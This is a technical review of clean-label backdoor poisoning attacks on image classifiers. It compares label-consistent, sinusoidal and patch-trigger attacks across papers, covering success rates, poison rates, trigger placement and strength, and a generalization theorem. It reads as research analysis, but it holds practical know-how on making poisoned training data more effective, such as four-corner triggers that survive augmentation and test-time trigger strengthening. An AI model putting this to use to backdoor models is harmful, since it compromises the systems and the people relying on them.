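In the worked example, an image with no useful content has a content score of 0, so it needs a trigger weight of 4 to reach a margin of 4. That weight moves the test image from $-4$ to 0, which is the decision boundary. The adversarially perturbed image starts at $-2$, so it needs a trigger weight of 6, which moves the test image past the boundary to 2.

Turner and colleagues tested this idea by adding random noise to the base images instead. A little noise helped the attack but a lot hurt it, as they would expect if very noisy images contain too little evidence against the label. This supports the explanation only indirectly. They picked the strength of each method by eye, using the largest change that left the labels plausible, and did not match the two methods on how hard the images were to classify. Interpolation at $\tau = 0.2$ may have made the images less hard to classify than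 the other method did.

### The loss without the trigger

The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from tracking the victim model's loss during training. Turner and colleagues poisoned 300 images of the automobile class with loss-maximising perturbations at $\varepsilon = 300$. They measured the loss on these perturbed images both with and without the trigger.

With the trigger, the loss on the poisoned images was similar to the loss on clean images, and often much lower. Without the trigger, the loss on the poisoned images stayed high until the end of training, and the model misclassified them even though its accuracy on ordinary test images was good. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern for the other nine classes.

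This result also addresses a limitation of the worked example, which holds the content weights fixed. A real network can change them, so it could have lowered its loss on the 300 images by learning to recognise their distorted content during its roughly 100 passes through the training set (100,000 steps of 50 images each). The loss without the trigger shows that it relied on the trigger instead.

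Turner and colleagues plotted these curves only for perturbed images, which weakens the experiment as evidence for the comparison. If the explanation is right, the loss on plain images should stay low after the trigger is removed. They could have tested this directly by taking the same measurement on the patch baseline.

Data augmentation may help the model learn the trigger for a similar reason. With the trigger in all four corners of perturbed frog images, random flips and crops during training made the attack more successful. Based on results for this one class, Turner and colleagues suspect that augmentation makes the whole classification task harder, which makes the trigger more useful by comparison.

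### What Yu and colleagues prove

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, turn part of this explanation into a theorem. In the attack they study, the trigger $P(x)$ is a faint change to the whole image that may differ from image to image, and the attacker adds it to both training and test images. In LC, the perturbation appears only in training, and the trigger is a separate patch. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to LC, but one of its conditions closely resembles what LC's perturbation does.

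The attacker adds $P(x)$ to a fraction $\alpha$ of the target class and leaves the labels alone. The first result concerns ordinary accuracy and holds for any trigger. With high probability, the trained network's error on clean data is at most

$$\frac{4 - 2\alpha}{1 - \alpha} \times (\text{error on the poisoned training set}) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The factor in front is about 4.2 when the attacker poisons 10% of the class. It grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, so the guarantee disappears when the attacker poisons the whole class. This is also the case in which the models of Alberti and colleagues and of Turner and colleagues failed on clean images of the target class.

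The second result concerns the attack itself. It compares the victim's network $F$ with a second network $G$, which in practice is one trained on clean data. It has three conditions:

- On target-class images with the trigger, $G$ gives the target class a probability of at most $\epsilon$ on average. In other words, the trigger makes a clean network fail to recognise the class.
- The triggers for images of other classes are similar to those for the target class. A number $\lambda$ measures the similarity, and it equals 1 when the attacker uses the same trigger everywhere.
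- The difference between $F$ and $G$ in the target-class output is nearly the same for the trigger alone as for an image with the trigger, up to an average gap of $\tau$. This difference is the part of $F$'s behaviour that comes from the backdoor.

If all three hold, then with high probability the share of triggered inputs that $F$ does not assign to the target class is at most

$$\lambda \cdot O\!\left(\frac{R + C}{\alpha} + r\right)$$

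Here $R$ is the average loss on the poisoned training set and $C$ measures how flexible the family of networks is. The remainder $r$ goes to zero as the number of poisoned images grows, $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ approach zero, and $\lambda$ approaches 1. In most cases, $C$ also goes to zero as the training set grows. So when the conditions hold well and the network fits the poisoned training data closely, the attack works on new images.

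The proof follows the same reasoning as Turner and colleagues' explanation. A low training loss means that $F$ assigns triggered target-class images to the target class. By the first condition, a clean network wouldn't do this, so the output must come from the backdoor rather than the image content. By the third condition, the backdoor responds in much the same way to the trigger alone. By the second, it responds similarly to the triggers on images of other classes, and applying the third condition again extends this to the full triggered images of those classes.

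The first condition formalises the idea of making an image hard to classify. A plain image with a small patch doesn't meet it, because a clean network still recognises the image, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. But the theorem only gives sufficient conditions for an attack to succeed, so it doesn't prove that an attack on plain images must fail.

The bound also contains unspecified constants, so it can't predict a success rate. The third condition depends on the victim's trained network, which the attacker can't inspect in advance. Yu and colleagues show that this condition holds if the trigger is a "shortcut", a change so simple that a linear classifier can tell triggered images from clean ones, but they assume that the networks respond to such simple features in a particular way. They prove this assumption for linear functions and simple transformations of them, but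 not for deep networks. They also point out that the conditions are complicated and that the bounds leave out the training process. The theorem therefore can't describe the early period in which a model may learn a trigger before the content.

### Testing the conditions

Yu and colleagues compared five kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training set, which is 500 images or 10% of the target class. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 or 32 out of 255. For each trigger, they measured the loss of a clean network on triggered images, which is high when the trigger spoils the content. They also measured the loss of a small two-layer network that classifies images as triggered or clean, which is low when the trigger is easy to learn. The ASR figures are for ResNet-18.

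| Trigger | Limit | Clean network's loss (high = content spoiled) | Loss in spotting the trigger (low = easy to learn) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random noise pattern | 16 | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
| One random noise pattern | 32 | 6.28 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| One adversarial pattern for all images | 16 | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% |
| One adversarial pattern for all images | 32 | 15.45 | 0.0001 | 92% |
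| Separate adversarial perturbation for each image | 16 | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Separate adversarial perturbation for each image | 32 | 16.38 | 0.35 | 80% |
| Shortcut noise | 16 | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Shortcut noise | 32 | 4.22 | 0.00001 | 93% |
| Yu and colleagues' combination | 16 | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% |
| Yu and colleagues' combination | 32 | 14.65 | 0.0001 | 99% |

These ASR figures include test images that already belong to the target class, so an attack with no effect would score about 10%. The attack with faint random noise scored 12%, so it practically failed.

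At the lower limit, neither property is enough alone. Separate adversarial perturbations spoil the content very effectively, but they have little in common for the network to learn, and the ASR is 22%. The ASR is 30% with shortcut noise, which is very easy to learn but leaves the content intact. Yu and colleagues reach 93% by putting shortcut noise in the upper left corner and an adversarial perturbation over the rest of the image. LC combines the two properties in a similar way, since its perturbation makes the image hard to classify and its patch is easy to learn.

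The random noise is the most interesting case for the non-adversarial attack because the trigger is fixed and was designed without a model. Yu and colleagues drew one pattern at random and added it to every poisoned image. At the higher limit it reached 99%. It also raised the clean network's loss from 2.40 to 6.28, so a strong enough fixed trigger can spoil the content by itself. However, this pattern is easier to see, because it changes every pixel value by 32, while LC's perturbation typically changes them by 5.4.

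The two measurements don't precisely predict how the attacks rank by ASR. For example, the single adversarial pattern at the higher limit spoils the content far more than the random noise does and is equally easy to learn, yet its ASR is lower. The table also doesn't show how a clean network responds to the same triggers. Some of these triggers make a clean network err, so a few of the "successes" may not be caused by the backdoor.

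### How size affects the attack

Yu and colleagues tested their own trigger at four sizes and three poison rates. On ResNet-18, the ASR was:

| Largest change to a pixel value | 300 images (6% of the class) | 500 images (10%) | 1,000 images (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 33% | 47% |
| 16 | 86% | 93% | 94% |
| 24 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 32 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The size of the perturbation mattered more than the number of images. With 300 images, doubling the limit from 8 to 16 raised the ASR by 72 percentage points, while more than tripling the number of images at a limit of 8 raised it by 33. Results were similar on VGG-16, an older type of network, where 300 images gave an ASR of 13% at a limit of 8 and 82% at 16. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ASR rose from 14% to 92% between the same limits when the attacker poisoned 0.8% of the training set, or 80% of the target class.

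Yu and colleagues' version of LC also worked better with larger perturbations. With 500 poisoned images, its ASR on ResNet-18 was 12%, 22% and 80% at limits of 8, 16 and 32. But they applied the limit to LC's trigger as well, replacing the visible patch with a faint pattern across the image. With its original settings, LC reached 96%. Because lower limits also made the trigger fainter, the low figures are a poor guide to how large LC's perturbation has to be.

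A final experiment tested whether the networks had learned the trigger even when it failed to change their predictions. Yu and colleagues gave the trained networks the trigger without an image behind it. At a limit of 8 and with 500 poisoned images, ResNet-18 assigned 92% of these bare triggers to the target class, and 98% when they were on a grey background. On full test images with the same trigger, the ASR was only 33%. The network had learned the trigger, but the content of the test images usually outweighed it. Yu and colleagues conclude that the stronger of the two determines the prediction, so a network that has learned the content well requires a stronger trigger.

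## How much success is lost when the perturbation is left out?

To measure what the perturbation contributes, an experiment has to change only the base images and keep the trigger, the dataset and the victim's training the same. Turner and colleagues did this in 2019, and Khaddaj and colleagues probably did it in 2023. In both studies the attack is weaker without the perturbation, but by very different amounts.

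### The original comparison

Turner and colleagues put the same corner pattern on plain CIFAR-10 images and on images with loss-maximising perturbations ($\varepsilon = 300$), and trained the same network each time. With plain images, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes, even when they poisoned 1,250 images, a quarter of the class. With perturbed images, it exceeded 50% for half of the classes when they poisoned only 75.

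They published the results for each class as curves, so the table below relies on their descriptions.

| Images poisoned | Share of the target class | Patch baseline | LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | Ineffective | Not substantially better than the baseline |
| 75 | 1.5% | Ineffective | ASR above 50% for half the classes |
| 300 | 6% | Weak | Substantially better for almost every class |
| 1,250 | 25% | ASR above 50% for one class | Substantially better for almost every class |
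| 5,000 | 100% | Model fails on clean target-class images | Model fails on clean target-class images |

The drop in success therefore depends on the poison rate. With 20 poisoned images, leaving out the perturbation makes little difference because the perturbed attack hardly works either. With 75, leaving it out removes most of the attack's success on many classes.

### Larger and cruder perturbations

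The loss also depends on the strength of the perturbation that the plain attack is compared with. In their earlier draft, Turner and colleagues tested perturbation limits of 300, 600 and 1,200 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 8, 16 and 32 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with airplane as the target class. With 75 poisoned images, the two larger limits in each norm gave an ASR above 70%, while the patch baseline was near 0%.

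That is a loss of about 70 points or more, but it overstates a careful attacker's loss, because the larger limits made some labels look wrong. At the usual limit of 300, the attack was weaker but still far better than the baseline.

Cruder changes to the base images recover part of the loss. Interpolation with a GAN helped most with 75 and 300 images. Turner and colleagues also tried blending the pixels of two images directly:

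$$x' = (1-\tau)\,x + \tau z$$

Here $x$ is the target-class image and $z$ is a random image from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes and image size. This method worked less well than the GAN but still beat plain images. It falls between the two forms of attack, because the attacker alters every base image but doesn't need a model to do so. So at least some of the benefit comes from making the images harder to classify by any means, and the adversarial calculation adds more.

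### Differences between classes

Perturbing the images helped for almost every class the attacker could pick, but the size of the effect varied by class. With 75 perturbed images, the attack success rate was above 50% for only half of the classes.

The success of plain attacks also varies a lot with the target class. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tested a clean-label patch on CIFAR-100, poisoning 20% of the target class, or 100 images. The ASR was 46.57% for one target class and 96.28% for another. The paper also develops ways of choosing which images to poison and may have used them here instead of picking images at random, so these figures aren't a clean measure of the ordinary patch attack. But the 50-point spread is larger than many of the differences that papers report between attacks, so a comparison that uses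 a single target class could easily overstate or understate the gap by a lot.

### Poisoning the whole class

An attacker using unperturbed images can try to compensate by poisoning more of them, but this stops working before the whole target class is poisoned. When every image in the class is poisoned, the model fails on clean images of that class. Turner and colleagues found that this lowered the model's overall accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

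Perturbing the images doesn't prevent this, since the trigger still appears on every training image of the class. But the limit matters more to an attacker using plain images, who needs more of them. For nine of the ten classes, 1,250 plain images were too few to reach an ASR of 50%, and 5,000 ruined the model's clean accuracy. Turner and colleagues tested no amounts in between, so their experiment doesn't show whether the patch baseline ever works well on those classes without a noticeable drop in clean accuracy.

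### Fainter triggers and data augmentation

The comparisons above all used a fully visible pattern in one corner and no data augmentation. An attacker who cares about keeping labels correct would probably also want a less obvious trigger, so Turner and colleagues tested fainter patterns on perturbed images. They added a fixed amount to the pixels that are white in the pattern and subtracted the same amount from those that are black.

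With dog as the target class and changes of 16, 32 or 64 out of 255, the ASR was near zero for 20 and 75 poisoned images but substantial from 300 upwards. At 300 images, each doubling of the change from 16 to 64 added roughly the same number of points, while going from 64 to 255 added almost nothing. With a change of 32, the attack succeeded on all ten classes from 300 images upwards. The draft doesn't give a numerical threshold for success, but the result still contrasts sharply with the patch baseline, which passed 50% on only one class despite using a fully visible trigger and four times as many images.

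Data augmentation was a bigger obstacle. Even on perturbed images, the one-corner trigger with a change of 32 had an ASR near zero for almost all classes and poison rates. Repeating the pattern in all four corners solved the problem. In a test with frog as the target class, the ASR was above 80% with 300 or more poisoned images.

In this setting the type of base image mattered less than whether the trigger survived the augmentation. Turner and colleagues didn't report results for plain images with either the faint patterns or the four-corner pattern, so the loss from leaving out the perturbation is unknown in the conditions closest to ordinary training. It could be smaller than in the basic comparison if augmentation pushes the model towards the trigger even when the images are plain, or larger because a faint trigger is harder to learn.

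### The 2023 comparison

Khaddaj and colleagues ran both forms of the attack to test a defence, not to compare them. They trained a small residual network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. They perturbed the images in two of their runs. In two others they left out the perturbation and, by their account, poisoned more images to make the attack effective.

To compare the runs, we need to know whether they used the same trigger, but the paper doesn't state which of its two types the clean-label runs used. One type is a fixed pattern in the top left corner, the same in training and testing. The other is a three-way trigger, which puts one of three patterns, chosen at random, on each poisoned training image and all three on each test image.

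The trigger was probably the same in both attacks, because the only changes mentioned are that the perturbation was left out and more images were poisoned. If the trigger was different, the comparison could be very inaccurate. In the paper's dirty-label runs at a poison rate of 1.5%, one trigger had an ASR of 88% and the other had 50%, which is a larger difference than the one between the plain and perturbed attacks.

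The high clean accuracy and the defence experiments both suggest that the poison rates are shares of the target class, so 1.5%, 5% and 10% probably mean 75, 250 and 500 images. In the defence experiments, Khaddaj and colleagues normally delete the 10% of training images that look most suspicious, but they delete 20% in one dirty-label run at a 5% rate because it has more poisoned images. If the clean-label rates were shares of the whole training set, the plain run at 10% would have twice as many poisoned images as that run and would need the larger deletion more, yet it gets the usual 10%.

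| Attack | Poison rate | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images | Drop in accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 1.5% | 86.89% | 75.58% | 11 points | 15.66% |
| Perturbed | 5% | 87.11% | 41.89% | 45 points | 58.57% |
| Non-adversarial | 5% | 86.94% | 71.68% | 15 points | 26.09% |
| Non-adversarial | 10% | 87.02% | 52.08% | 35 points | 50.62% |

A second table in the paper swaps the clean accuracies of the last two rows, but the two values differ by less than a tenth of a point, so the swap doesn't affect the comparison.

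### Why a drop in accuracy is not an ASR

The paper's main table reports accuracies, and the attack success rates (ASRs) appear only in an appendix. Someone who reads only the main table might mistake the drop in accuracy for the ASR, which is higher in all four runs.

Even a perfect attack leaves accuracy at 10%, because the attacker's label is correct for images of the target class. Clean accuracy is 87%, so the largest possible drop is 77 points.

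We could try to correct for this by dividing each drop by 77. For the perturbed attack, this gives 15% and 59%, very close to the measured ASRs of 16% and 59%. For the non-adversarial attack, it gives 20% and 45%, about six points below the measured ASRs of 26% and 51%.

The likely reason is that the model already misclassified some of the images without the trigger. If it classifies a clean image of a dog as a horse, and the trigger changes the prediction to the target class, the ASR goes up but accuracy stays the same. The non-adversarial attack may succeed more often on such images, where the content gives the model weak evidence for the correct class. Khaddaj and colleagues don't report the breakdown needed to confirm this. No single factor converts one measure into the other, so the estimates below use the ASR wherever possible.

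### Points lost and images needed

Leaving out the perturbation lowers the ASR by 32 points at a 5% poison rate, from 58.57% to 26.09%. The plain attack therefore succeeds a little under half as often as the perturbed one. This is the only rate at which Khaddaj and colleagues tested both forms.

We can also ask how many more plain images an attacker needs to get the same effect. The plain attack with a rate of 10% still has a lower ASR than the perturbed attack with 5%, so matching the latter takes more than twice as many images, assuming that the ASR keeps rising with the poison rate in the usual way. For a closer estimate, suppose that the perturbed attack's ASR rises in a straight line between its two measured points. It would then reach 50.62%, the result of the plain attack at 10%, at a rate of

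$$1.5\% + \frac{50.62 - 15.66}{58.57 - 15.66} \times 3.5\% \approx 4.35\%$$

The plain attack needs $10 / 4.35 \approx 2.3$ times as many images to achieve this effect. The same calculation for an ASR of 26.09% gives a factor of 2.1. If the ASR instead rises linearly with the logarithm of the poison rate, the factor is about 2.5 in both cases.

It is uncertain whether the percentages refer to the target class or the whole training set, but these ratios are the same either way, because the conversion to images is the same for both forms and cancels out. The ratios do change with the measure used to match the two attacks. Matching them by accuracy on triggered images, again with a straight line, gives factors of about 2.5 and 2.6, because accuracy makes the plain attack look weaker than it is.

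The results of Turner and colleagues imply a much larger loss. With 75 poisoned images, the perturbed attack's ASR exceeds 50% on five of the ten classes. They call the unperturbed baseline ineffective at this rate, and its ASR for airplanes was near zero. If the other classes were similar, leaving out the perturbation lowers ASR by around 50 points or more on those five classes.

For equal effect, take an ASR of 50% as the goal. Five classes reach it with at most 75 perturbed images, and nine classes fail to reach it with 1,250 plain ones. At least four classes must belong to both groups. For those, the plain attack needs more than

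$$\frac{1{,}250}{75} \approx 17$$

times as many images, and there may be no number that is enough without poisoning so much of the class that the model fails on clean images.

### Why the two studies differ

The factors of about 2 and at least 17 are hard to reconcile, especially as both groups used CIFAR-10, residual networks and no augmentation. Part of the difference is that the larger factor covers only the classes where the perturbation helped most. But the attacks also performed differently. If the poison rates of Khaddaj and colleagues refer to the target class, their plain attack reached 51% success with 500 images, while that of Turner and colleagues stayed below 50% on nine classes with 1,250. On the same assumption, the perturbed attack of Khaddaj and colleagues did worse than that of Turner and colleagues. It reached only 16% with 75 images, while the earlier attack exceeded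 50% on half of the classes with the same number.

The training procedures differed greatly. Khaddaj and colleagues trained for 24 passes through the data in batches of 1,024, or roughly 1,200 steps, because they needed to train a very large number of models quickly. Turner and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps in batches of 50. Shorter training could explain the weaker perturbed attack, since the model has less time to develop a strong response to the trigger, but it doesn't easily explain why the plain attack did better.

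The trigger might explain the high success rate. If the clean-label runs used the three-way trigger, each test image carried three patterns, which would help the attack if the model had learned each one only weakly. The target class could matter just as much. Khaddaj and colleagues don't name it, and they may have happened to use one on which plain attacks work unusually well.

Turner and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, because the trigger is certainly the same in both attacks and the results cover all ten classes. It is therefore better evidence of how much the perturbation adds to a small corner patch in long training. But the later study suggests that the success lost without the perturbation is not constant. With a different training procedure, and possibly a different trigger, an attacker could recover most of it by roughly doubling the number of poisoned images.

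### Newer comparisons

Later papers often include a plain clean-label patch as a baseline, but few compare it with perturbed images carrying the same trigger. *Hide in Plain Sight* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to make this comparison. Its method is meant to let people find out whether a company has trained a model on their data without permission. The data owner adds a trigger to some of their images before publishing them, and later checks whether the model responds to it.

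On CIFAR-10, with 25 poisoned images and a VGG-16 network, a clean-label patch attack had an ASR of 2.98%, and the paper's own method had 82.29%. The paper's method optimises the trigger on a surrogate model, adds it to otherwise unaltered images, and strengthens it at test time, for example to three times its original strength. The 79-point difference therefore comes from a better trigger, not from perturbing the base images.

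The paper also gives the wrong baseline for clean-label attacks. It says the method raises their success from 7.28% to 82.29%, but 7.28% is the figure for the dirty-label patch attack in the same table. The clean-label figure is the 2.98% above, barely higher than the 1.34% for a model with no backdoor.

No known comparison from 2025 or 2026 keeps the trigger fixed and changes only whether the base images are perturbed, though one could easily be in the appendix of a paper about something else. Researchers have recently focused mostly on improving other parts of the attack. Yang and colleagues, for instance, compare families of triggers under matched conditions. Their results can show which trigger works best on unperturbed images, but not how much a perturbation would add to its success.

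## Why does the sinusoidal attack sometimes match the perturbed one?

Papers that include both kinds of clean-label attack usually compare SIG with LC. SIG often does about as well, and sometimes better, although it leaves the base images alone. This doesn't contradict the large benefit that Turner and colleagues found from perturbing the images, because SIG also uses a different trigger. If everything except the base images and the trigger is equal, the difference between the attacks is

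$$S_{\text{SIG}} - S_{\text{LC}} = \big(S_{\text{SIG}} - S_{\text{patch}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{LC}} - S_{\text{patch}}\big)$$

Here $S$ is the ASR, and "patch" is the patch baseline. $S_{\text{SIG}} - S_{\text{patch}}$ is the gain from replacing the corner patch with a wave on plain images. $S_{\text{LC}} - S_{\text{patch}}$ is the gain from perturbing the images and keeping the patch. When SIG matches LC, these gains are equal, but they could both be large or both be zero. Papers rarely report the patch baseline next to SIG and LC, so it's usually impossible to tell which.

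### Matching at zero and at 100%

In some comparisons, SIG matches LC because both fail. Yang and colleagues tested the two attacks on four datasets, including CelebA-8, a set of celebrity faces in eight classes. They let each pixel value change by at most 10 out of 255, or 16 for IN-100.

| Dataset | Images poisoned | Share of the target class | LC | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 0.57% | 0.36% |
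| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 0.15% | 0.35% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 6.11% | 7.17% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

These conditions disadvantage both attacks. A limit of 10 is half the strength that Barni and colleagues used for traffic signs. If the limit also applies to LC's patch, the patch is far fainter than the usual black-and-white one. In Turner and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, LC hardly worked with 20 images.

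The same experiment shows how much the trigger matters. With the same limit and again 20 plain CIFAR-10 images, Yang and colleagues' fixed checkerboard pattern reached 95.72%. SIG and the checkerboard attack differ only in the pattern, so the choice of pattern accounts for the 95-point difference. For comparison, leaving out the perturbation lowered Khaddaj and colleagues' result by 32 points.

In other comparisons, both attacks nearly always work. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), a paper on removing backdoors, adds the trigger to 80% of the target class, or 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, for both SIG and LC. With half of the class poisoned, a repair study from September 2026 measured attack success rates of 99.92% for LC and 98.08% for SIG. Poisoning this many images brings both attacks so close to 100% that their success rates can barely differ, however much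 the perturbation helps at lower poisoning rates.

### BackdoorBench

The most useful evidence would come from poison rates between these extremes. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks, including SIG and LC, at poison rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, on four datasets and four network architectures. It built a shared codebase for attacks and defences because differences in set-up made published results hard to compare.

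These appear to be shares of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10 they correspond to 50, 250, 500, 2,500 and 5,000 images, or 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the target class. One of their measurements for LC fits this reading. Before any defence, the model's accuracy on a sample of clean training images was 99% at the 5% rate but 92% at 10%. One would expect a drop of this size if the model had started to fail on most clean images of one of the ten classes, as Turner and colleagues saw when they poisoned a whole class.

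Without a defence, the ASR usually rises with the poison rate. Wu and colleagues plot the values as curves and put the numbers in a supplement and an online leaderboard, so the paper itself doesn't rank SIG and LC numerically. The comparison is also harder on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where each class makes up only 1% and 0.5% of the data respectively, so a clean-label attack on one class can't reach the benchmark's higher poison rates.

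### An active-learning study where SIG does better

*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, the paper on active learning, contains the clearest published claim that SIG beats LC. Its "CL" attack uses loss-maximising perturbations of up to 32 out of 255 per pixel value, so it is a version of LC.

The researchers started with a trained model and built a pool of new images by distorting test images until the model misclassified them. In each of ten rounds, the model selected 1% of the pool for labelling and continued training. For each target class, the attacker, who could inspect the model, picked the images the model was most uncertain about and repeatedly altered their noise, blur, brightness and contrast. After each change, the attacker added the trigger and kept the version that made the model most uncertain, to make the model more likely to select it.

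The table shows the final ASR after 15 rounds of this optimisation, averaged over all ten target classes, with poisoned images making up 1% of the pool. "Entropy" and "least confidence" are two rules for selecting the images for which the model's predictions are least certain. In the "all included" runs, the researchers forced every poisoned image into the first round.

| Dataset | Attack | All included | Entropy | Least confidence | Random selection |
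|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LC | 66.6% | 33.8% | 34.9% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SIG | 60.3% | 48.1% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | LC | 47.6% | 22.4% | 23.8% | 13.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | SIG | 31.5% | 34.2% | 34.8% | 21.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | LC | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | SIG | 94.3% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 84.4% |

SIG outperforms LC on all three datasets when the model selects the images. On CIFAR-10, it also does better for nearly every target class: more than half of the classes exceed 50% with SIG, while more than half stay at or below 30% with LC. But when all the poisoned images enter training, LC is ahead by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Fashion-MNIST. The paper's conclusion that SIG is consistently more effective therefore depends on the selection step.

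The paper's tables and a figure caption show LC stuck at around 10% on SVHN, though the text gives this result for CIFAR-10. If the ASR counts all test images, a trigger with no effect averages exactly 10% over ten target classes, because the model assigns each image to one class. So LC seems to have had no effect on SVHN, even with every poisoned image included. SIG reached 84% there with only about a tenth of the poisoned images, chosen at random.

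The number of selected images doesn't explain why LC falls behind on CIFAR-10. The entropy rule picked 74% of the poisoned images for both attacks. LC had reached 55.1% when the pool held half as many poisoned images and all of them were used, so 74% of the full number should do at least as well, but it reached only 33.8%. SIG improved with the number of images, as expected, from 46.0% with half to 48.1% with the selection and 60.3% with all of them. The paper doesn't explain LC's drop, but the optimisation may interfere with LC's perturbation, since both change the same images.

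This study is also an unusual test of SIG because the model already misclassified every base image in the pool, which is roughly the condition that LC's perturbation is meant to create. The attacker then optimised the images against the victim's own model. The wave had a strength of 50, compared with 20 in Barni and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments. By the definition used here, this version of SIG doesn't count as non-adversarial, even though its trigger is fixed.

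### Whole-image wave against small patch

Because the wave covers the whole image, its faint changes add up. In the $\ell_2$ norm, a wave of strength $\Delta$ on a CIFAR-10 image has a size of

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{3{,}072}{2}} \approx 39\,\Delta$$

if no pixel value hits the end of its range. That is about 780 at strength 20 and 1,960 at strength 50. Turner and colleagues usually limited LC's perturbation to 300, so the "unperturbed" attack can change an image more than the perturbed one does.

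An adversarial perturbation makes images far harder to recognise than a regular pattern of the same size does. Still, a strong wave may make some target-class images harder to recognise, so SIG might get part of LC's advantage without computing a perturbation. Strong random noise had this effect in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Measuring a clean network's loss on images with the wave would show whether SIG has it too.

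Patch size matters too. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt LC with 500 poisoned images, a 3-by-3 patch and a perturbation limit of 16. The attack succeeded in 86 of 100 trials, each with a newly trained model and one randomly chosen test image. When they varied the patch size, they found that success depended strongly on it, and concluded that researchers should compare backdoor attacks only when their patch sizes are identical. Comparisons of SIG with LC don't meet this condition, since SIG has no patch.

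Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested LC under standard conditions, again with 500 poisoned images and training from scratch. Success fell to 1%. The patch was larger, at 5 by 5, but no pixel value in a poisoned image could differ from the original by more than 8, even within the patch. The victims were also more common networks, trained with data augmentation. The result shows that perturbing the base images isn't enough when the other conditions are unfavourable, but too many conditions changed at once to tell which one caused the drop.

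### Data augmentation

Random cropping affects a corner patch much more than a wave. A common version adds a border of four pixels around a CIFAR-10 image and cuts out a random 32-by-32 window. The window can start at nine positions in each direction. A 3-by-3 patch in the bottom-right corner survives whole at five of them and disappears at two. Over both directions, this gives

$$\Pr[\text{whole patch}] = \left(\frac{5}{9}\right)^2 \approx 31\%, \qquad \Pr[\text{no patch}] = 1 - \left(\frac{7}{9}\right)^2 \approx 40\%$$

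In the other 30% or so of cases, part of the patch remains. Even a patch that stays whole usually shifts slightly, and a horizontal flip moves it to the other side of the image.

A crop that cuts into one edge leaves the opposite edge intact, so with a patch in every corner, at least one patch always stays whole. This probably explains much of Turner and colleagues' result with faint triggers, where LC's success rate was near zero with one corner patch but LC worked well with four. Cropping and flipping only shift the stripes of the sinusoidal wave, which still covers at least 28 of the 32 columns after any such crop.

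Wu and colleagues saw a similar contrast during training. In most of their runs, the model fitted poisoned images faster than clean ones. BadNets, which uses a small patch, was an exception. The loss on its poisoned images fell more slowly, although the model eventually learned the backdoor well. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch is too small to withstand augmentation. BadNets changes the labels, so this result concerns the trigger, not the perturbation.

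A comparison of SIG with one-corner LC under augmentation therefore favours SIG. Some versions of LC avoid this problem. For example, *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* puts the pattern in all four corners, so two papers can both report results for "LC" while using very different triggers.

### Trigger strength in training and at test time

The papers also set the trigger strength differently. Barni and colleagues often tested with a stronger wave than they had trained with, while Turner and colleagues mostly used a fully visible patch for both training and testing. Wu and colleagues trained and tested SIG with strengths from 5 to 40. A stronger wave at test time was more likely to activate the backdoor, but only above a threshold. For LC, they varied the trigger's visibility from 0.1 to 1, and the ASR dropped considerably below 0.2.

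A stronger trigger at test time can't help if the model hasn't learned the trigger. When Yang and colleagues made the test-time triggers 1.5 times as strong on CIFAR-10, the success rate of LC went from 0.57% to 0.52% and that of SIG from 0.36% to 0.37%. But when they trained with their checkerboard at a strength of only 4, its success rate was 37.47% when tested at that strength and 95.92% at a strength of 10. Turner and colleagues had found the same improvement with faint patches.

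This could easily reverse a ranking. If the model has partly learned both triggers, the attack whose trigger is strengthened more at test time will look better, even if the model learned that trigger less well. A fair comparison needs one result with both triggers at their training strength and another with both strengthened by the same proportion.

### Poison rate and target class

A poison rate of 1% can describe very different attacks. In the active-learning study, the poisoned images make up 1% of the pool, and the model also selects 1% of the pool in each round. When the study forces the selection of all the poisoned images, the first round of new training images consists entirely of target-class images with the trigger. When the entropy rule selects the images, about three quarters of that round is still poisoned. In BackdoorBench, 1% means 500 poisoned images scattered among 49,500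 clean ones.

Two experiments may not be comparable even if they use the same poisoning percentage and define it the same way. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set, the success of the attacks changed a lot, without a consistent trend.

The choice of target class can favour either attack. In the active-learning study on CIFAR-10, SIG did best when the target was airplane and also did well on ship, where LC did not. LC consistently did well on bird. Airplane is class 0 in the usual numbering, and researchers often use class 0 as their only target. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* uses it for both attacks, as does Yang and colleagues' main comparison. If the pattern from the active-learning study holds more generally, this choice makes SIG look better than it would on average across classes.

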